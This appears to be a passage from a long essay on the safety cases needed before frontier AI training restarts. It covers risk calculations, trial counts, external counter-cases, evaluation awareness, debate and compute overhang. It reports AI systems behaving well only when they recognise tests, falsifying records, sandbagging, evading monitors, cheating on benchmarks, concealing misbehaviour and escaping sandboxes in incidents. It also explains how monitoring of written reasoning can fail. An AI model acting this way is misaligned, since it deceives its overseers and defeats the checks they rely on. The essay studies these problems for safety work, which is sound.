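
If the authors can't answer an objection, they have to give up the sub-claim. The top claim then fails as well, unless the rest of the argument can support it.

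### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds.

The simplest argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To support this, developers try as hard as they can to make the system behave dangerously and fail. Researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute and elsewhere published a template for this argument in 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. An inability argument doesn't hold for long after a restart, because the purpose of restarting is to build more capable systems. It would already be hard to argue that a model as capable as Astra could not cause a catastrophe by hacking.

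Developers can also argue that safeguards outside the system would prevent a catastrophe even if the system acted to cause one. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives an example of this argument. A team plays the part of a hostile system and tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the results to estimate how well a real hostile system would do. The estimate holds only if the team is at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the system is.

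In an argument from trustworthiness, developers concede that the system could cause a catastrophe but claim that it will behave as they intend. Two of the three safety case sketches that Anthropic published in 2024 are relevant here. One relies on examining the model's internal workings, and the other on showing that training gave the model no incentive to scheme. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched another approach, in which AI systems learn to be honest by debating each other. These arguments would matter most late in a restart, but they have the least evidence behind them so far.

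The last kind of argument is deference, in which people accept a credible AI adviser's judgement that a system is safe. They first need a reason to believe the adviser, which means another safety case, probably one based on trustworthiness. Deference can therefore be used only in later safety cases, after the first has been made with another kind of argument.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on arguments from trustworthiness and deference as AI improves. A restart case should state in advance when that change will happen. Otherwise, a developer could start claiming that its model is trustworthy just because its safeguards are no longer good enough.

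Most work on safety cases for frontier AI is still at an early stage. Anthropic says its documents only sketch the structure of an argument, and that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent" and goes back to older safety engineering to rethink the foundations of these cases.

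### How a restart differs from a release

A safety case for restarting research has to cover the training process as well as the finished model that testers can examine before release, because a model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September did so during a training run. A model also changes as it trains, so a test from the first week may be out of date by the fourth. The case has to specify how often staff will repeat the tests and which results would stop the run.

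Most of the systems that a restart case covers don't exist yet, so whoever writes it can limit it to a range, such as a quarter more compute and a maximum score on certain tests of hacking ability. If a model went beyond the range, the case would expire and training would stop until somebody wrote a new one.

Several developers would probably restart at once, so a risk limit that seems strict for one training run can be quite loose for the whole industry. If five companies each carried out 20 training runs, and each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 1 per cent.

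Theft matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a thief who copies a model doesn't copy the monitors and barriers around it. A restart case that relies on these external safeguards holds only while the model stays on the developer's systems, so it must also show that nobody can steal the model.

The case also has to cover who stops the work after a failure, how quickly they can do it and what they can undo. A company can often withdraw a released product and go back to an older version, but after a restart, the faulty model may already have helped to train its successors.

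### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, three days before the company resumed training its most capable models. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

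The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants both people and AI agents to check training data for flaws that would let a model score well by cheating. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds for blocking a run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make monitoring it much less useful.

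To test containment, staff would use saved versions of models in training to attack the sandboxes, then repair any gaps. They would also test every service a model could reach, such as a stored copy of the web, which would have been useful before the September incident. Records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can edit. A run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert about it.

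OpenAI's operational guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, give more detail on how to test the argument. Someone other than the case's author writes a dissent, looking for gaps and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's claims. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, staff begin a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

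Another requirement, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is that developers should be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models. Without those records, a company could switch off a misaligned model and keep training new ones on its output.

These guidelines are much more specific than the conditions OpenAI had announced for its restarts, and a company that followed them would probably catch many mistakes. But it could complete every item and still not know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, similarly considers the guidelines a good aspirational list but doesn't think that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards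 stopped it. That seems right, because a company that counted only successful escapes might not notice that its models' behaviour was getting worse if a good sandbox kept containing them.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out the use of models inside and outside the company. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

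### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to estimate the risk of a restart is to break a catastrophe into three steps: a system is misaligned, the safeguards fail to contain it, and people cannot reverse the failure. The risk is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two.

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. If it is, there is a 1 per cent chance that the safeguards fail, and if they do, a 5 per cent chance that nobody can reverse the failure. The risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the limit in the example top claim.

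This formula is correct, but developers can easily put the wrong numbers into it. They might take the 1 per cent from tests of the monitors and the 5 per cent from separate shutdown drills, and multiply them as if the two kinds of failure had nothing to do with each other. Now suppose that the same administrator password controls both the monitors and the shutdown system, and that a misaligned system gets hold of it one time in ten. When it does, the safeguards fail half the time, and half of those failures are irreversible. In the other nine cases, the original numbers hold. The risk is then:

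0.2 × (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.005

The total risk is about 1 in 200, or 50 times the original estimate, and the shared password accounts for 98 per cent of it. Making the monitors ten times more reliable in the ordinary cases would reduce the total by less than 2 per cent. Giving the shutdown system its own password would reduce it far more.

A single cause can defeat several backups at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Shared causes of failure are common in software too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million test cases each. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict.

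AI safeguards may be especially likely to fail together, because one company often builds both a model and the AI that monitors it, using similar data and methods. OpenAI describes its protections as layers that reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. Layers reduce that dependence only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, so a restart case should include a search for anything that could disable two of them at once.

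### How many trials are enough?

Developers can estimate some of these probabilities by running trials. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with this confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if they allowed for one failure.

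If the risk is broken into steps, 300 clean trials would support the 1 per cent figure for the safeguards and 60 would support the 5 per cent figure for recovery, making 360 trials instead of 30,000. But the 60 recovery trials would have to begin with the sort of failure that a misaligned system would cause, such as one in which the system has the password, so drills that begin with an ordinary power cut would not count. Confidence would also fall, because the chance that two independent 95 per cent bounds both hold is only about 90 per cent. Neither set of trials would provide any evidence for the 20 per cent chance of misalignment, which in this example is somebody's judgement.

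Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure, so manufacturers rely instead on their knowledge of how each part fails. AI developers have the advantage of being able to run thousands of trials at once, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a model fails.

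The trials also have to be independent and representative. If 30,000 trials are small variations on 30 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would only show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. As OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges, test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If engineers repair a safeguard after a failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different safeguard.

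### How much risk is acceptable?

Other industries have had to set numerical limits on risk. These limits depend partly on how many people could die and whether those people chose to take the risk.

| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Damage to the core of an American nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year, as an objective |
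| Death of a British worker from a hazard at work | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| British nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Health and Safety Executive, 2001) sets out the British industrial limits. These are the highest risks the regulator will normally tolerate, and companies must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The limit is higher for workers than for the public because workers accept the risk in return for a job. If frontier AI research restarted, nearly everyone on Earth would be in the position of the public.

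None of these limits transfers easily to AI. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of one death a century. An accident that killed all eight billion people alive would have to be limited to a chance of 1 in 800 billion a year to keep the same average. No evidence about AI could show that the risk is that low, so a regulator who adopted this limit would in effect ban the work permanently.

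Few people have proposed a numerical limit on acceptable risk for AI. Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one, as physicists did for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if that chance had been more than about three in a million. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of catastrophe under Plan A, roughly 15 per cent, is about 50,000 times as high.

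A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe from the whole restart would be close to the lowest that anyone could hope to support with trials. British regulators tolerate the same risk of death for an individual member of the public each year. But a restart would expose everybody to the risk together, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be 800,000 lives. Accepting that risk is hard to defend unless waiting is also dangerous.

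The signatories should set a limit on the chance of catastrophe before anyone writes the safety case, because a limit chosen afterwards will tend to be slightly higher than the case's estimate. They should apply the limit to the combined risk from all developers and training runs. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and that a safety case should ideally give an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe. If a guarantee is infeasible, PauseAI would have to demand a very low bound instead of the guarantee it demands now.

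### Who argues the other side?

People who set out to prove that something is safe tend to notice the evidence that helps them. Nancy Leveson (2011) makes this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She wants engineers to look for ways a system could be dangerous instead of arguing that it's safe.

A safety case can be accepted despite serious flaws, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, was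 supposed to catch such problems but approved the work without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators review every safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. OpenAI's dissent is a modest version of this and a good idea, but the person writing it works for the company and knows that colleagues want the run to go ahead. Someone outside the company who would gain nothing from the run should write the main counter-case and include a separate estimate of the risk.

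Outsiders have begun some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards. Apollo is sending six people for four months. It will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs sub-claims about questions like these, and a company could be wrong about any of them.

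The assessors' freedom has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, explain how such limits affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

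Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify. She wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Her argument is a good reason not to trust a safety case written today, and researchers could usefully spend a pause doing the work she proposes.

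Reviewers can miss errors too, and a regulator could test them by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them and nine genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 60% of them, so there were about 15 and six remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to find, so more than six probably remain. If a reviewer found none of the planted errors, as QinetiQ might have done, the regulator would at least learn that the review was unreliable before the work began.

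### Contents of a restart case

A safety case for restarting frontier AI research would need to contain at least:

- A top claim that names the developers, the sites, the permitted work and the period, and defines catastrophe.
- The risk limit for all that work together, with proof that the signatories chose it beforehand.
- The range of capabilities that the case covers, and the tests that show when a model has left it.
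- The kind of argument that supports safety at each level of capability, and the point at which developers would start to rely on trust.
- Evidence about the training process, including cheating and attempted escapes in earlier runs.
- The number of trials behind each estimate, how much the trials differed from each other, and every failure.
- A search for shared causes, such as one password or one AI model that several safeguards depend on.
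- Evidence that nobody can steal the models, from tests by attackers with resources close to a government's.
- Results of unannounced shutdown drills, and records that trace what each model has helped to build.
- A counter-case by outsiders with its own estimate of the risk, the developers' replies, and the objections that nobody has answered.
- A report from independent reviewers that includes what they could not examine.
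- A list of events that suspend the case, with the name of the person who must then stop the work.

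## Can a safety case cover systems more capable than the people judging it?

The worked example of a safety case started from a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, a figure based only on judgement. Developers would like to replace it with test results. But a misaligned system may be capable enough to recognise a test and work out that failing would lead to retraining, which gives it a reason to behave well until the test is over. An aligned system would also behave well, so a good result doesn't show which kind of system was tested.

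Judging a system more capable than its evaluators is harder than judging a human expert. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still ask how earlier patients fared, but an AI system's past results are misleading if it behaves differently when people are checking.

### What is a passed test worth?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a belief. Let *m* be the chance of misalignment before the test, *q* the chance that a misaligned system passes, and *a* the chance that an aligned one passes. After a pass, the chance that the system is misaligned is:

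*mq* / (*mq* + (1 − *m*)*a*)

Suppose that *m* is 20 per cent and *a* is 95 per cent rather than 100, because even an aligned system makes honest mistakes. These numbers and those in the later calculations are invented.

| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 20.7% |

If both kinds of system pass equally often, a pass gives no evidence about which kind a system is. In the bottom row, a pass is slight evidence that the system is misaligned, because a misaligned system that is trying hard to pass makes fewer mistakes than an honest one.

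Running more tests helps only if the system fails to recognise some of them as tests. Suppose a misaligned system fails 5 per cent of tests and an aligned one never fails. If the tests are independent, 100 passes in a row reduce the chance of misalignment from 20 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the tests share some sign that lets a misaligned system recognise them and pass every one. After 100 passes the chance of misalignment is still 2.6 per cent, and further passes cannot bring it below 2.4 per cent.

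### Do models recognise tests?

Current models can often tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

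Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured what a model can recognise when prompted. A model may not notice the same things on its own or act on what it notices. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly, even though the models' honesty was in doubt.

In a joint study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test changes how models behave. Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Recognising the test was therefore at least part of the reason the models behaved well.

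Nobody had set out to teach the models this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced it to reinforcement learning meant to make its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. During that reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Hobbhahn adds that when his team filtered such remarks out of the examples for a small alignment training run, the remarks still became more common during the run.

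One of these tests checks whether a model under pressure will falsify records. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or to stop writing such reasoning down. Both explanations predict the same excellent score, so these results are a real example of the problem in the table.

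Other evidence suggests that recognising a test matters less than this. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48 per cent of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better under test. Covert actions were rarer in samples where the model mentioned testing, but only because the test scenarios differed from each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't prove that a good result is false.

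A falling rate of such remarks isn't very reassuring either. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often or mentioned its suspicions less often. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts. Researchers learned this from the model's internal workings.

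Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, but this is slow. Hobbhahn says he had to rebuild one because a model in the o4-mini series rejected the successor described in it as impossible. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo and criticises Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The criticism seems fair. A restart agreement should specify what happens when an evaluator can't reach a conclusion, and the safest rule is to count the assessment as missing evidence that the developer must supply in another way.

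### Less readable reasoning

Much of this research relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra in September, stated that Astra's chain of thought was harder to use for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. The score on OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent, according to Forkast.

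When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded from its other tests that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor.

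Part of the evidence for that conclusion is that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often. If the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, it may instead have misbehaved just as often as Sol while the monitors caught half as much of it. OpenAI has other reasons to prefer the first explanation, but it can't tell which is right from the count alone.

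Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's reasoning will very probably no longer do the job it does now. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning should therefore include a test of how readable the reasoning still is, and should lapse if a new model fails that test.

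### A capability that nobody could measure

Concealment is not the only thing that can make a test unrepresentative. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

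| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of the tests |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That judgement was probably right, but it is weak support for a restart. A restart case covers only a stated range of capabilities, and staff who can't measure a model to within a factor of 24 may not know when it has left that range.

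### Checking in small steps

One proposal is to advance gradually, so that each generation of AI helps people check the next. The first generation can be too weak to deceive its testers. Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's review (2026), Anthropic found no dangerous misaligned goals and thought the model very unlikely to be able to hide any. A system that passes on these grounds could then examine its slightly more capable successor, as the AI researchers in Plan A are meant to do.

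Anthropic's argument gets weaker as models improve, and it already has a gap. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's admission that a model's underperformance could easily go undetected if it were subtle enough and the model never mentioned it.

The weakest part of this approach is the assumption that a trusted system can reliably judge a more capable one. Suppose ten generations separate today's systems from superintelligence, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving a misaligned successor. The chance of at least one wrong approval is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10), and after that a misaligned system would judge its successor. Taking 20 steps of half the size helps only if it cuts the chance of error at each step by more than half. At 1 per cent per step the total is still 18 per cent, while at 0.5 per cent it falls to just under 10 per cent.

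People would also have to check any AI systems used as checkers. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that humans may struggle to verify this oversight. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* says that most of Anthropic's report on that model is Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. AI checkers from several companies would be less likely to share a model's blind spots, though those companies often train on similar data.

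### Looking inside

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could get around concealment because a system that controls its behaviour may not control the internal signals behind it. Hobbhahn reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. He thinks questions about cause and effect remain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a related experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users.

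According to *Section 4a*, researchers using these methods regularly found internal signs of concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning gave no hint of it. But a safety case has to assume that if researchers find nothing, there is nothing to find. That is the weakest premise here, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether they have explained a model completely.

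Consider a misalignment detector that never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean result can reduce a 20 per cent chance of misalignment to 1 in 10,000 without other evidence only if the detector misses no more than about 1 misaligned system in 2,500. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to test it on about 7,500 deliberately misaligned models, with hidden aims as varied as real ones might be, and it would have to catch them all. A detector that missed one in five would still reduce the 20 per cent chance to under 5 per cent, which is useful but not nearly enough to support the safety case by itself.

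Developers would also have to avoid training the model against the detector, which OpenAI warns may teach it to escape detection.

### Debate between AI systems

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, considers how people might train a system whose answers they can't judge. It concerns a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

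During training, two AI systems argue over a question. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A person, or a model that imitates human judgement, judges only a small claim at the end of one line of argument. If both systems play well, this should give the same verdict as examining every possible line, just as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

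The safety case has four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate well.
2. A system that debates well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues make the suitably cautious assumption that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. If the system takes 10,000 actions between resets, and 50 well-chosen bad ones would be enough for a disaster, the error rate would have to stay below 0.5 per cent.

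The first claim seems the weakest. It depends on an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the system is not holding back high-reward strategies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust one and call this a major gap. Their argument also requires debates in which no one can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and human judges without serious systematic errors. In experiments so far, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that result has not carried over to cases where the debaters knew little or nothing extra.

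Even if all of this worked, the fourth claim would limit the method to cases where a few mistakes do little harm. After a restart, a single mistake might be enough to cause the worst failure. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument this way, though they hope better techniques will change this.

### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would be the most direct way for people to check a system more capable than they are. Finding a proof may take extraordinary ability, but a simple program can verify each step, whether or not the author was honest.

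Finke takes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative. Researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, then write the safety requirements in formal language. The resulting program would come with a proof that it meets these requirements. Such a proof might rule out harmful outputs or put a limit on their probability. David Dalrymple and colleagues surveyed similar approaches in 2024. Finke suggests that a restart might have to wait until developers can produce such proofs for systems that deliver a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI.

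Extracting the algorithm from a frontier model may be impossible in practice, but the weakest premise is that people can define "harmful". Engineers can prove that a program never writes to a forbidden part of a computer's memory because they can define that exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulating a minister or designing a subtly dangerous drug. A proof about the real world also depends on a mathematical description of it, and does not cover whatever that description leaves out. Proofs could still be valuable for narrower sub-claims, such as that a sandbox has no route to the internet, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes.

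### The first-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book opposes building superintelligence with anything like present methods, doubt that any such evidence could be enough. Like Scher and colleagues, they hold that once a system is able to take over, alignment must work the first time. A weaker system may behave well because it is aligned or just because it has no opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody has a blueprint for predicting how a system will behave in new circumstances.

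On this view, success is still possible. Engineers sometimes get things right the first time when they understand the principles well and can test the parts under realistic conditions. The argument is that AI researchers have neither advantage, so even if their first attempt were going to succeed, they could not know that in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is more hopeful about alignment, accepts much of this. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that developers lack a reliable, fast way to see all their errors.

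The argument is less convincing if no sharp line separates systems that could take over from those that couldn't. How capable a system must be to take over depends partly on the defences around it, so better defences would let people study more capable systems before facing one that could succeed. Misaligned systems might also make clumsy attempts that fail, which would give people more than one chance to learn. But developers still have to decide at some point to give a system real power, and they can't rehearse that decision at full scale.

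### Does experience with earlier models help?

Others think that earlier models provide usable evidence about later ones. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists experience with earlier models among the grounds for its expectations. On this view, systems should be bad at hiding their aims before they are good at it, so people should catch some early cases.

Suppose that, over five generations, testers would catch a misaligned system 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and never raise a false alarm. If all five come up clean, the result depends on where misalignment comes from:

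- If a flaw in the training method makes every generation misaligned or none, the chance of missing it five times is about 0.9 per cent. The clean record reduces a 20 per cent chance of misalignment to about 0.24 per cent.
- If misalignment can arise afresh in any generation, only the latest test bears on the latest model, and the chance falls only from 20 to about 18 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about whether more capable systems will behave like earlier ones. People who trust experience expect the same training methods to produce similar systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect new abilities to bring new behaviour. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the first view is more reasonable when each increase in capability is small.

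METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because a company that notices these faults would probably notice more dangerous ones. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR has a point, but people can't tell from the faults they catch how many they miss. Developers also tend to train away the faults they find, so finding fewer could mean that models have improved or that they hide their faults better. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's own review was not fully independent because OpenAI had to approve its publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

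### What would change minds?

Successful predictions might persuade people who doubt present methods. Before training a new model, researchers would use their understanding of its training and internal workings to write down how it will behave in untested situations. If they were right for several successive generations, across large gains in capability, it would be harder to claim that they didn't understand the underlying principles. A blind contest would also help. One team would train a hundred models, some with hidden aims, and auditors using only weaker AI would have to identify which ones had them. Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that none of the models had a real opportunity to take over, so even perfect results probably wouldn't persuade them completely.

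People who trust experience should change their minds if a widely used model turns out to have had a hidden aim while passing every test. They should also worry if auditors keep missing planted aims as models improve, because the detection rates their argument relies on would be falling faster than they assumed.

Researchers could gather evidence on both views by repeating the test in which o3's rate of falsifying records fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. This time, they would suppress the internal signs that the model recognises a test. If the rate stayed near 0.7 per cent, the training probably made the model better behaved. If it climbed back towards 95 per cent, the training had mostly taught the model to behave when it recognises a test. Interfering with a model can make it misbehave for unrelated reasons, so they would also need to run the test with equally strong random interference.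 Researchers could do this during a pause because the experiment uses an existing model.

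## Could demanding conditions make the outcome worse?

Experiments like that one take time, and stricter conditions for a restart generally mean a longer pause. A long pause could be more dangerous than a short one if computing power builds up in the meantime, somebody runs a secret project, or the agreement falls apart. It also postpones any good that superintelligence might do.

### Compute overhang

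Forethought's July 2026 critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would create a compute overhang. Regulators would hold back AI software from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips would be useful for safety research while the deal held, but if it collapsed, somebody could use them to set off an intelligence explosion.

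AI systems that do AI research need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so more chips make an intelligence explosion faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes it about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases in compute by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, and four by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

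Dangerous algorithms would accumulate too, as companies published new ones and regulators banned the riskiest. A government that broke the deal could then start using all the banned ones at once. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion, and any government that feared a rival might start one would have a reason to start its own first.

The estimated speeds are probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting a week to see whether an idea worked, and more chips won't shorten them. If such waiting makes up a tenth of a year-long explosion, it would still take about 37 days, so the explosion of 2040 would be roughly 10 times as fast, not 600. That is still alarming, but inspectors would have weeks to notice it instead of hours.

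The overhang also matters less to people who are already very pessimistic. If an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But Forethought considers a world where a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. In that world, the overhang could create a new danger.

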